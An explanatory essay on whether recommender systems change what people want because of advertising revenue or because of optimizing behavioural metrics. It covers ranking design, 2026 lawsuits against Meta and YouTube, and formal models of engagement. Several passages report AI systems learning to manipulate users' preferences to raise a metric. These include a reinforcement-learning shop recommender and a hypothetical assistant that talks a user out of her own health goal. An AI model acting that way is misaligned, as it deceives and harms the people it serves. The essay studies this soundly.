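# Do recommenders change what people want because of advertising or because of optimization?

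## What recommenders optimize and what counts as a preference shift

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each one. The Facebook News Feed, the YouTube homepage, Google News and the product carousels of online shops all use recommenders. Some tool of this kind is hard to do without, because people publish far more every day than anyone could look through. Critics have blamed recommenders for political bias, radicalization and much else. One of their complaints is that a recommender may change what people want, so that they become easier to retain or satisfy. Some who make this complaint blame advertising and the companies that depend on it, while others blame optimizing hard for clicks and watch time, whoever does it.

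### How a feed is built

Most companies keep their algorithms secret, but the general design is known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, used company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found the same stages on all the major platforms they could document. Automated moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. An algorithm that needs little computation then picks plausible candidates from what remains. On YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's documentation for developers. A model that needs more computation scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score. A last pass adjusts the order, for instance to keep a single news story from filling the page, and the user gets the top of the list.

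The score matters most for what follows. For each candidate, machine-learning models estimate the probability that this particular user will like it, share it, comment on it and so on. Engineers train these models on records of past behavior and judge them by their accuracy. The system multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

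The industry calls recorded activity such as clicks, watch time, comments and return visits "engagement", and a platform that ranks in this way "optimizes for engagement". No platform optimizes for engagement alone. Thorburn and colleagues note that platforms add other terms to the sum, such as a penalty for news that is probably low-quality, and give some reactions a negative weight.

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) uses the 2025 version to trace how the system handles one post, a paying subscriber's reply, for a viewer who does not follow the subscriber. The post starts as one of about 1,700 candidates. The system discards it if it is more than 48 hours old or if the viewer has already seen it. A model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the weighted sum of these predictions is the post's base score.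 The system multiplies that score by 0.75 because the post comes from outside the viewer's network, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the base score under the code's default settings. If the post still ranks high enough, it enters the timeline, where the software inserts advertisements at fixed positions.

The 2025 release did not include the weights, so outsiders could see which reactions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 algorithm gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, and that the reply weight had fallen to 5.0 in the weights X published in August 2026.

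Changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts, as an invented example shows. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply, while post B has 20%, 5% and 0.2%. Counting only those three reactions, A scores 0.205 under the 2023 weights and B scores 0.177, so A comes first. If the reply weight is cut to 5.0 and the other two stay the same, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.16, so B comes first even though the predictions about the user haven't changed. Li and Gao describe the predictions as forecasting and the weights as a judgment by the platform. That is mostly right, though some companies delegate part of the judgment to an algorithm. Thorburn and colleagues list Google and LinkedIn among those that let an algorithm choose weights to maximize one overriding metric, such as retention (whether users keep coming back).

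Whatever the user does with the feed becomes new training data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats this as a closed loop in which small distortions compound. One source of distortion is that people can click only on what the system has shown them, so a missing click may mean either that the user disliked the item or that it never appeared.

Recommenders also differ in how far ahead they optimize. A myopic system tries to get the best next response from the user, while a long-horizon system tries to get the largest total over many later responses. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz of Google's research division say that most research and practice is myopic (*Recommender Ecosystems*, 2024). De Pasquale and colleagues likewise call reinforcement learning, the usual method for long-horizon training, largely experimental in this field. But Carroll,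 Dragan and colleagues saw long-horizon training as a growing trend and pointed to work at YouTube and Meta (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022).

### Benefit, profit, metric and behavior

People arguing about recommenders tend to conflate four things. The user's benefit is what the service is worth to the person using it. The company's profit comes from advertisers, subscribers or sellers. The metric is the number that engineers try to raise as a proxy for benefit, profit or both. The learned behavior is what the trained system does. Things can go wrong when a company with a certain source of revenue picks a metric, when training turns that metric into behavior, or when that behavior acts on the user.

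Benefit and profit are the easiest pair to distinguish. Someone who finds a good recipe in two minutes and closes the app has benefited but has seen very few advertisements.

Metrics diverge from benefit partly because benefit is hard to measure. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a shop's system records the purchase of a camera, but the camera's value to the buyer depends on how well it serves them over the following years. A listener's satisfaction with a playlist is also generally unobservable. Companies therefore rely on behavioral proxies, which are measures of behavior that stand in for something harder to measure. These proxies can mislead even about users' current preferences. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's feed, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based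 algorithm selected for them.

Optimizing a metric can also hurt the company. Clickbait raises clicks today but reduces the trust that brings people back. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses clickbait as a standard example and notes that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer time horizons. Similarly, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) notes that a repetitive feed may be more engaging in the short term but make the service worse over time.

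The least intuitive gap is between the metric and the learned behavior. Engineers specify what to maximize, and training finds a way to do it that nobody wrote down. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems (2022)* describes a shop whose recommender, set to maximize sales, learns to shift customers' preferences to their detriment, though nobody intended it. Training can also fall short of the metric. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that models trained on observational logs can underestimate the value of items associated with minority users, and the system then gets less engagement than it could have.

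### What counts as a preference shift

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference as any conscious or automatic mental process that produces a sense of liking or disliking. They group preferences with the states of mind about how the world ought to be, whereas beliefs are about how it is. A preference shift is therefore a change in what a user wants or values, not a change in what the feed shows or what the user clicks.

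Tastes drift without any help from software, so blaming a recommender for a shift requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, compare the way a person's preferences evolve under the system with the way they would have evolved had the system done nothing. Write θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … for the person's successive states of mind, π for the system's policy (its rule for choosing what to show) and π₀ for a policy of inaction. The system influences the person if

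P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀),

that is, if the probabilities of the various paths differ between the two policies. The right-hand side is the difficulty, since nobody can observe the same person in a world without the feed. The 2022 paper approximated it, in simulation, with the preferences users would develop if a recommender showed them items at random. A random feed is still a feed, so this is a rough substitute.

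Other changes can look like preference shifts. For example, Dana uses a video platform where survivalist videos, which are about storing food and water for disasters, grow from 2% to 20% of all viewing between January and June.

Suppose first that Dana has had a real preference shift. By January she had seen a fair number of these videos and found them dull; she cared about cooking and music. By June she values self-sufficiency for its own sake. She would choose a survivalist video over a cooking video from a full catalogue or on a different app, and she would not feel this way without the months of recommendations.

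If Dana grew up camping, always liked practical skills, and had never come across such videos, then the recommender found a taste that was already there. This case is hard to tell from a true shift. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried (2026)*, a theoretical paper on consumer learning, starts from the observation that people often need experience to discover what they value. It shows that a rational person who is still learning can produce the shifting and inconsistent evaluations that psychologists take as evidence that people make up preferences on the spot. Boutilier and colleagues add that users often lack fully formed preferences, and that the recommender may influence how they form. There is probably a continuum between finding a taste and making one.

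The total can also rise while Dana stays the same. If people who dislike survivalist videos leave the platform and enthusiasts join, the average moves. The loop De Pasquale and colleagues describe can produce something like this, because users whom the model predicts badly get worse recommendations and engage less. Only data that follow the same individuals over time can rule out this explanation.

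Or Dana may have fallen into a habit. She watches survivalist videos for an hour every night and wishes she were asleep instead. Her viewing has changed, but not her values. Under Franklin and colleagues' broad definition, an automatic pull like this counts as a preference, so the boundary between habit and preference is partly a matter of terminology. The distinction still matters because a timer that ends the session at eleven might cure Dana's habit but wouldn't reverse a change in what she cares about.

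Finally, a video may have persuaded Dana that the power grid is likely to fail this winter. She still wants a safe household, but now thinks that requires keeping forty liters of water in the basement. If she also concludes that the government is unprepared and starts voting differently, her political attitude has changed, perhaps entirely because of the new belief. Carroll and colleagues (2024) find it strange to call such a case a change of preference, but they concede that current methods of inferring preferences from behavior don't separate beliefs, passing urges and lasting values. Surveys of political attitudes have a similar weakness, since a change in either beliefs or values can change a person's answers.

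We can't tell from the platform's own figures which of these has happened. Standard engagement metrics neither reward nor penalize a change in preferences, so a system could overwrite what a user wants and still score well as long as the user stayed engaged (Carroll et al., 2022). Asking users whether they are satisfied has the same problem. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that it becomes impossible to know whether a system serves its users very well or has changed them to suit its service.

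### When a shift is objectionable

Many preference shifts are welcome. Good teachers and good arguments change what people care about. Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots as products that may be valuable mainly because they influence the user. If Dana had come to value self-reliance through a first-aid course, few people would object.

The formal definition of influence does not separate good influence from bad. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, a system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob now never wants to see them, but after the exposure he would want to always see them, even if he later lost his taste for them. The same mathematics can also describe influence that looks desirable, so judging whether influence is good requires something beyond the definition.

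One way to judge a preference shift is by the person's own view of it. Franklin and colleagues stress that people have preferences about their preferences. For example, someone may have a prejudice and wish to be rid of it. But approval after the fact is weak evidence, because the shift may have produced the approval. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to keep her eating healthily. The assistant instead soothes her worries about health until she is content with fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified. Refusal beforehand isn't decisive either, since a prejudiced person may refuse to hear the argument that would change their mind. Carroll and colleagues also consider a strict rule that accepts influence only if every version of the person, before and after, prefers it to inaction. In Bob's case only inaction meets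 this rule, and the rule would probably forbid a good deal of education.

A preference shift can also be judged by the process that caused it. Franklin and colleagues draw on the argument that people whose wants have changed through an unconscious mechanism cannot correctly understand why they have those wants, which interferes with their autonomy. On that account, learning is acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not. The process seems a better guide than the first criterion, although the two work best together. A shift is most clearly objectionable when it happened in a way the user could not notice or reflect on and produced a result the user would have refused. It is worse still if the platform got most of the benefit.

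### The two explanations

According to the business-model explanation, recommenders shift preferences because of how companies earn money and what their managers choose. Advertisers pay for attention, so managers pick metrics that reward holding it, and they tolerate the effects on users. The general premise is that business models "drive the design decisions that algorithm designers make", as Edelson writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*.

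The optimization explanation holds that any sufficiently strong optimizer of a behavioral proxy will tend to shift users' preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others and users who hold them score higher on the proxy. This applies regardless of who owns the system or how the owner makes money. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made this claim about algorithms that maximize clicks, and Carroll and colleagues (2024) extend it to AI systems optimized to satisfy users' future preferences. On this view, the incentive exists whenever shifting preferences would raise the system's measured performance, even if no one intends the shift and the system has not yet learned to produce it.

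## The case against advertising and corporate choices

Critics who blame the business model argue that advertisers pay for attention, and pay extra to reach people whose responses a system can predict. They also argue that managers keep their engagement goals even when their own staff warn them of harm to users. The claims about revenue are mostly a matter of arithmetic, while the claim about managers depends on what particular people decided. Lawsuits and former employees have supplied a good deal of evidence about those decisions in 2026.

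### What an hour of attention is worth

Social media companies settled on advertising for ordinary commercial reasons. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman, in an essay for the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, point out that a social network usually becomes more useful as more people join, and people join more readily when it is free. Zuckerman had also seen the alternatives fail as one of the first employees of Tripod, an early web-hosting company. Tripod tried dozens of revenue models over five years, including subscriptions and branded merchandise, and advertising was the one that got it funded.

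A service of this kind earns roughly

revenue = hours of use × ads per hour × price per ad.

Advertisers often pay by the thousand views. A hypothetical service that shows 60 ads an hour at $10 per thousand views would earn 60 cents (60 × $10 ÷ 1,000) from each extra hour a person spends on it. If a change to the ranking kept 100 million people on the service for ten more minutes each per day, the service would earn another $10 million a day.

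Another hypothetical service charges a flat $12 a month, whether a subscriber watches for one hour or a hundred. An extra hour of viewing brings in no direct revenue and slightly raises bandwidth costs. Longer viewing may make the subscriber more likely to renew, so the service still has a financial incentive to increase it, but the link between viewing time and revenue is looser.

The 60 cents probably overstates what an additional hour brings in. Advertisers' budgets don't grow just because people scroll for longer, and a larger supply of ad slots should push down the price of each. This weakens the incentive to keep people scrolling but, in most cases, doesn't reverse it.

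A bigger difficulty for the critics is that an hour earns the same 60 cents whether it came from better videos, autoplay, a bad habit or a real change in what someone wants. A company therefore has a reason to want more of people's time, but no special reason to change their preferences unless that is a cheap way of getting the time.

### Why predictable users are worth more

Ad targeting bears more directly on people's preferences. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman distinguish "surveillant" advertising, which depends on tracking people's behavior in detail, from advertising that uses readily available information, such as a user's listed interests. Surveillant advertising is usually more lucrative, and they consider it the main model for social media.

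Another invented example shows where the extra money comes from. Suppose that Dana, the viewer who drifted toward survivalist videos, is at an in-between stage. Each day she is equally likely to be in the mood for camping or cooking. She clicks on 2% of the ads that match her mood and none of the others, and an advertiser pays $1 for each click. If the system can't detect her mood, half of its ads will match it on average. She then clicks on 1% of the ads she sees, so an hour with 60 ads brings in an average of 60 cents.

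If tracking lets the system read Dana's mood correctly, the same hour brings in $1.20. It also brings in $1.20 if Dana stops having cooking days, which makes her easier to predict but no more interested in advertised goods. The company therefore has an incentive to narrow her tastes, whether or not anyone there has thought of it.

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, built a theory around this kind of incentive in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In Zuboff's account, Google discovered in the early 2000s that data left over from its search engine could predict which ads people would click, and it began to sell advertisers the benefit of those predictions. Competition then drove companies to improve their predictions, first by collecting more data and later by intervening in what people did, because the surest way to predict behavior is to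 shape it. Zuboff calls this last stage "economies of action".

This part of the critics' case comes closest to a claim about preferences, but it also has the weakest evidence. Some of Zuboff's main examples concern behavior rather than preferences. One is Pokémon Go, a mobile game that led players to businesses that had paid to appear in it. A player who follows the game to a restaurant has changed where they eat that night, but not necessarily what they like.

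Ending tracking would remove much of the reward for predictability, but a service that matched ads to the topic of each page would still earn more from longer visits. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman say that both kinds of advertising encourage platforms to capture attention.

They also worry about advertisers' influence, since a company that answers to advertisers and shareholders will tend to put them ahead of users. But advertisers sometimes want the same things as the people defending users. In 2017 several large brands stopped buying ads on YouTube after newspapers found their ads running alongside extremist videos, and YouTube tightened its rules on which videos could earn money. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) describes an economic model by Madio and Quinn in which contentious material raises users' demand for a platform, and the platform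 removes it only to attract advertisers.

Advertisers restrain platforms only in narrow ways, though. Brands object to their ads appearing next to a beheading video, but they have no obvious reason to object when a feed slowly shifts a user's interest from cooking to survivalism and the user buys more camping equipment as a result.

### Where the critics disagree

Zuboff blames a market logic that she considers separable from the technology. An early example in the book is the Aware Home, which engineers at Georgia Tech designed in 2000. Sensors throughout the house were to record its occupants, but the engineers assumed that the data would belong to those occupants. Zuboff contrasts this with later smart-home products that send such data to companies, and attributes the difference to the market logic. She also argues that this logic extends beyond advertising, just as mass production extended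 beyond the Model T.

The Aware Home is a good example for surveillance because it shows that sensors can be used without selling the data they collect. It is weaker evidence against the optimization explanation. Nobody proposed training the Aware Home to maximize how much its occupants used it, so it doesn't show how a strong optimizer would behave under a kinder owner.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, proposes a more concrete remedy. He would have people pay for search and social media and be paid for the data they contribute. In *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018), he argues that smartphones, the internet and even the algorithms would be tolerable if companies did not earn their money from third parties who want to change users' behavior. In a TED talk the same year, he compared his proposal to television, which he thinks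 improved once viewers began paying for services such as Netflix and HBO.

Zuboff rejects the second half of that proposal. In a 2019 interview with *The Guardian*, she compared bargaining over who owns personal data to bargaining over how many hours a seven-year-old may work.

Lanier blames the business model, but the mechanism he describes sounds a lot like the optimization explanation. In one of the book's examples, a program offers people something to buy five seconds after they finish a cat video. Occasionally it tries four and a half seconds instead, and it keeps whichever interval works better. No one has to understand why that interval works. The program can run the same way when the goal is a subscriber's renewal instead of a sale.

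Tristan Harris puts more weight on competition and product design. Harris worked at Google as a design ethicist and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against manipulative design. In the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*, he compared compulsive phone-checking to playing a slot machine, according to The New Indian Express. Harris and the Center say the industry is in a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", in which each company must match its rivals' tricks or lose users' time to them.

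In a 2017 TED talk, Harris described how competition leads companies to adopt autoplay. YouTube starts playing the next video automatically. Netflix sees its share of people's time shrinking and does the same with the next episode, and then Facebook makes the videos in its feed play automatically. Harris usually blames advertising for this competition for attention, but Netflix carried no advertising at the time. His example suggests that companies can compete for attention without selling it to advertisers.

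Substack, which hosts paid newsletters, makes the most optimistic case for changing the business model. *The internet needs better rules, not stricter referees*, its response to the 2021 leak of Facebook's internal documents, traces social media's harms to the sale of attention. The company argues that people will read things that agitate them but "won't hate-pay or doom-subscribe". Substack takes a cut of its writers' subscription income, so it stands to gain if readers and writers believe this.

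The argument is plausible for someone who reads a columnist to be annoyed, but much less plausible for someone who has come to share the columnist's anger, since that reader will pay gladly. A payment is evidence of what a person values now, but it is little evidence of how they came to value it.

### What managers chose

Advertising revenue alone doesn't determine which metric a company uses. In 2012 YouTube's managers set a target of one billion hours of viewing a day, according to *Measure What Matters* (2018) by the investor John Doerr. They defended viewing time as a better sign of satisfaction than clicks, because people soon abandon a misleading video. Facebook likewise presented its 2018 ranking change, which favored posts that started conversations, as good for users. Choosing an engagement goal is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, and critics need to show that managers kept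 such goals after learning of the harm.

Frances Haugen, who leaked the Facebook documents, testified to the US Senate in October 2021 that the company's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but refused to because they put profits first. In March 2026 the BBC added accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders, mostly about competition between TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

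One of them, Matt Motyl, ran large experiments on the ranking of Meta's feeds between 2019 and 2023. Like the critics, he said that the longer people stay, the more ads Meta sells. He also said that Meta launched Reels, Instagram's competitor to TikTok, in 2020 without sufficient safeguards. An internal study he shared found that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than on the main Instagram feed, hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement were 7% more prevalent.

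Another former senior employee said Meta's staffing followed the same priorities. The company put 700 people into expanding Reels but refused its safety teams' requests for two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. Motyl added that safety staff needed the Reels team's consent to introduce new protections, and that this team had a reason to refuse because toxic material got more engagement.

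A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, had worked on reducing "borderline" content, the industry's term for legal but harmful posts, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting such posts when users were engaging with them. He recalled that this was because Meta was losing to TikTok and its share price was suffering.

Meta denies deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain, and TikTok called the claims about it fabricated. The internal documents are better evidence than the recollections. In one study, people at Facebook concluded that the financial incentives created by its algorithms did not appear to fit the company's mission, and warned that feeding users "fast-food" would work only for so long. Tim's account is the only evidence of who made the decision about borderline posts and why.

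If the accounts are accurate, they strongly support the claim that managers put growth ahead of safety. They support the claim about advertising less strongly, because Tim's superiors were worried about a rival and the share price, which could also worry managers at a subscription company.

In one example from TikTok, the money would have come from users. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) describes court records in which employees warned that minors were appearing in sexual content that viewers could pay to see, with TikTok profiting from the payments. In the same records, an executive complained of fighting for months with colleagues who did not think the harms were severe enough. If the warnings were right, a company can be tempted to tolerate serious harm even when no advertiser is involved.

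Testimony in the BBC's reporting also fits the optimization explanation. Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, said that engineers had no control over the deep-learning model and that each piece of content was just a number to them. They relied on separate safety teams to remove harmful posts. As TikTok revised the algorithm almost weekly to gain market share, Ding began to see more borderline material, which appeared only after users had been browsing for a while. On this account, managers pursued market share, and the trained system found borderline videos that served that goal without anyone at TikTok choosing them.

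An internal Meta study described a related error. People react disproportionately to posts that outrage them, and the algorithms "presume that users like that content and want more of it". This mistake about what users want could happen even if nobody's preferences changed.

The clearest description of a changed person in the BBC's report comes from Calum, a user who is now 19. He said an algorithm had radicalized him from the age of 14 and led him to adopt racist and misogynistic views. He also said the videos reflected an anger he already felt. His memory alone can't establish whether his values changed, he acquired new beliefs, or the feed matched a disposition he already had.

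### The Los Angeles verdict

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as KGM. It was the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). KGM testified that she started using YouTube at six and became addicted to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

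Associated Press' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that the jury found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and found that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming KGM. The jury also found that the companies knew the platforms could be dangerous for minors, failed to give adequate warning, and acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

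The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and split the punitive damages in the same proportion, $2.1 million and $900,000. Ten of the 12 jurors supported the findings, one more than required. A Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. By mid-July both companies were appealing, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

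Some evidence is directly about what managers wanted. KGM's lawyers showed the jury a Meta document with the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied in testimony that people who were having a bad experience would have no reason to keep using the product. This is the usual defense of retention as a metric, and it is reasonable for many products. It fails in the cases the critics care about, because people also come back when they have a compulsive habit or when their preferences have changed to suit the service.

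The verdict is weaker evidence about preference shift than about negligence. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, so KGM's lawyers built the case on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. According to The Indian Express' *Social media addiction trial* (2026), Judge Carolyn Kuhl said that jurors would have to determine whether the harm came from other people's content or from the companies' own design. Jurors were told not to consider the content of the posts and videos.

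That instruction excluded most of what would matter to a question about preferences. To show that a recommender changed what KGM wanted, her lawyers would have needed to examine which items it chose for her over the years and how her wants changed in response. Infinite scroll doesn't require a recommender, since it also works on a purely chronological list.

Much of what KGM described resembles Dana's nightly habit more than a change of values. She testified that she would run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received, and that she struggled to concentrate because she wanted to be on her feeds. She also said that she developed body dysmorphia as she compared herself with others and used beauty filters. How much she valued her appearance may have changed too, but the jury did not have to decide whether it had, or whether Meta and YouTube would have built different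 products if they had earned their money another way.

The companies disputed causation as well. They pointed to abuse KGM had suffered at home and said her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. According to YouTube's data, she watched Shorts, its scrolling feed of short videos, for an average of about one minute a day. The law required her to show only that the platforms were a substantial cause, not the sole one, so the jury could accept much of this defense and still find for her.

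Researchers also disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an article hostile to the lawsuits, quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi of Brown University at length. Some researchers think compulsive use shares enough features with addiction, such as loss of control and continued use despite harm, to justify the diagnosis. Others object that the studies rely on self-reports, that the findings haven't been replicated, and that many heavy users show no real impairment unless they already had problems.

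Nesi would keep the word "addiction" for the small number of people whose use seriously impairs their lives and who can't stop. She argues that a precise claim about those users makes a stronger case for holding platforms accountable. That seems right, and it fits the verdict, which concerned one heavily affected person and is therefore a poor guide to what feeds do to the average user. The dispute matters less for preference shift, since a person's values could change a great deal without anything resembling addiction.

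### The states' case against Meta

A much larger case went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. The states alleged that Meta had designed features of Instagram and Facebook that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, had misled the public about the risks, and had illegally collected data from children under 13. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these claims, which Meta denied.

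The trial lasted just over a week. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, testified that the company was obsessed with gaining users and that its internal studies showed young people having harmful experiences far more often than it admitted publicly. The states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of promoting a feature that nudged teenagers to take a break even though very few of them used it.

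Meta and the states settled on August 26, and the judge approved the agreement within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The settlement left the allegations undecided. It suggests that Meta preferred paying to continuing the trial, but an innocent company might also prefer that if it feared a hostile jury or embarrassing documents.

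Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, an average of at most $1.7 billion a year. That is less than 3% of Meta's 2025 net income, which was roughly $60 billion according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). The immediate effect was larger, as legal expenses of about $10 billion, which the newspaper ties to the August agreement, helped cut Meta's third-quarter operating income by 37% from a year earlier.

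Only one Los Angeles jury has ruled on the claims about addictive design. The next trial there, involving two more teenagers, was due to open in early November, but Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2 (The Straits Times, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026). Thousands of lawsuits are still pending.

Courts in New Mexico have also found against Meta, mostly for deception. In March a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, and later penalties brought the total to $942 million. In September a jury in a separate privacy case found that Meta had made misleading statements about several matters, including whether it profits from misinformation or hate speech. A judge set the penalty at $25 billion in October, and Meta says it will appeal. These findings support the critics' complaint that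 Meta hid things from its users, but they don't establish that its feeds changed what anyone wanted.

Under the August settlement, Meta's users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. They can also choose a feed that isn't personalized. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the agreement reduces the hours Meta can sell without changing how it sells them.

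If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) puts Meta's total payments for all the states and territories at up to $18 billion, of which $5 billion depends on similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework could succeed only if all other social media platforms followed. Meta obviously benefits if its competitors are bound by the same rules. But the states accepted the conditions as well, which suggests they took seriously the problem Harris describes, that teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

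## Why a well-meaning platform can still go wrong when it learns from clicks

Suppose a platform sells no advertising and its managers want only to benefit its users. They still have to decide what to show, and nearly all they can observe is behavior, such as what people click, how long they watch, and when they leave. A company like this can serve people badly while sincerely trying to please them, so greed is not the only possible cause.

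### The host and the potato chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a well-meaning platform to a party host in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). A guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

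A well-meaning platform can still go wrong if it assumes that people's behavior directly shows what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an outsider who built a browser plugin to re-rank the feed for users' own good would also have only engagement to go on. The same problem arises outside feeds. *The Inversion Problem*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, describes an algorithm that learns to predict a radiologist's on-the-spot diagnoses, when the hospital wants the radiologist's considered judgment.

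In the 2022 model, each user has two selves. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. The impulsive self reacts only to the item at hand. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self can choose to leave.

Three properties of the content determine what happens:

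- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- *q*, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self wants another.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

Time spent on one item could have gone to something else, and we can set the value of that something else at 1. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − 1 from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of those costs 1. So

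average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether.

With no moreishness, a longer span means both longer sessions and happier users, so engagement is a sensible guide. Moreishness breaks the link. Here is what the formulas give for *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.5:

| Moreishness *p* | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
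|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily more moreish, sessions would triple in length and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the highest engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. They connect this to people who quit social media "cold turkey", often after being among its heaviest users.

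Suppose the platform had improved its content instead, raising the span from 0.5 to 0.8 with no moreishness. The average session would again be five items, but the net benefit would be 10 rather than 1. Managers who looked only at average session length couldn't tell the two platforms apart.

Moreish content can also be valuable. A gripping documentary, for example, may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. When value rises with moreishness, pushing for engagement can benefit users at first and harm them only when it goes too far.

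Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. The second case can arise even if the user never acts on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may sit through a long series of videos when a short one would have done. In the model, two lessons worth 3 each give a net benefit of 4, while four lessons worth 1.5 each give a net benefit of only 2 but get more engagement.

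Conversely, if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement is nearly the best thing a platform can do for its users, so the theory doesn't imply that engagement is always a bad metric. Finding out whether it is a good metric for a given feed requires experiments that compare what people engage with and what they say they want.

Two of the model's assumptions are somewhat doubtful. It assumes that the reflective self knows roughly what a visit will be worth, so no user is worse off on average for visiting. Real users may judge this less carefully. The model also defines what is good for the user as what the reflective self wants. That seems right in the chips example, but someone who plans an evening of lectures and watches comedy instead hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

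### Two videos

In January, Dana cared about cooking and music. A platform could offer her a compilation of kitchen accidents, which she would watch for 40 minutes, or a lesson on sharpening knives, which she would watch for 15. On reflection, she would say the compilation was worth little and the lesson much more.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes each item by its "enrichment", which is its real value to the user, and its "temptation", which is its immediate pull. In this simple model, people weigh both when they choose what to watch and when they rate it afterwards, but they give enrichment more weight in the rating because rating involves more thought.

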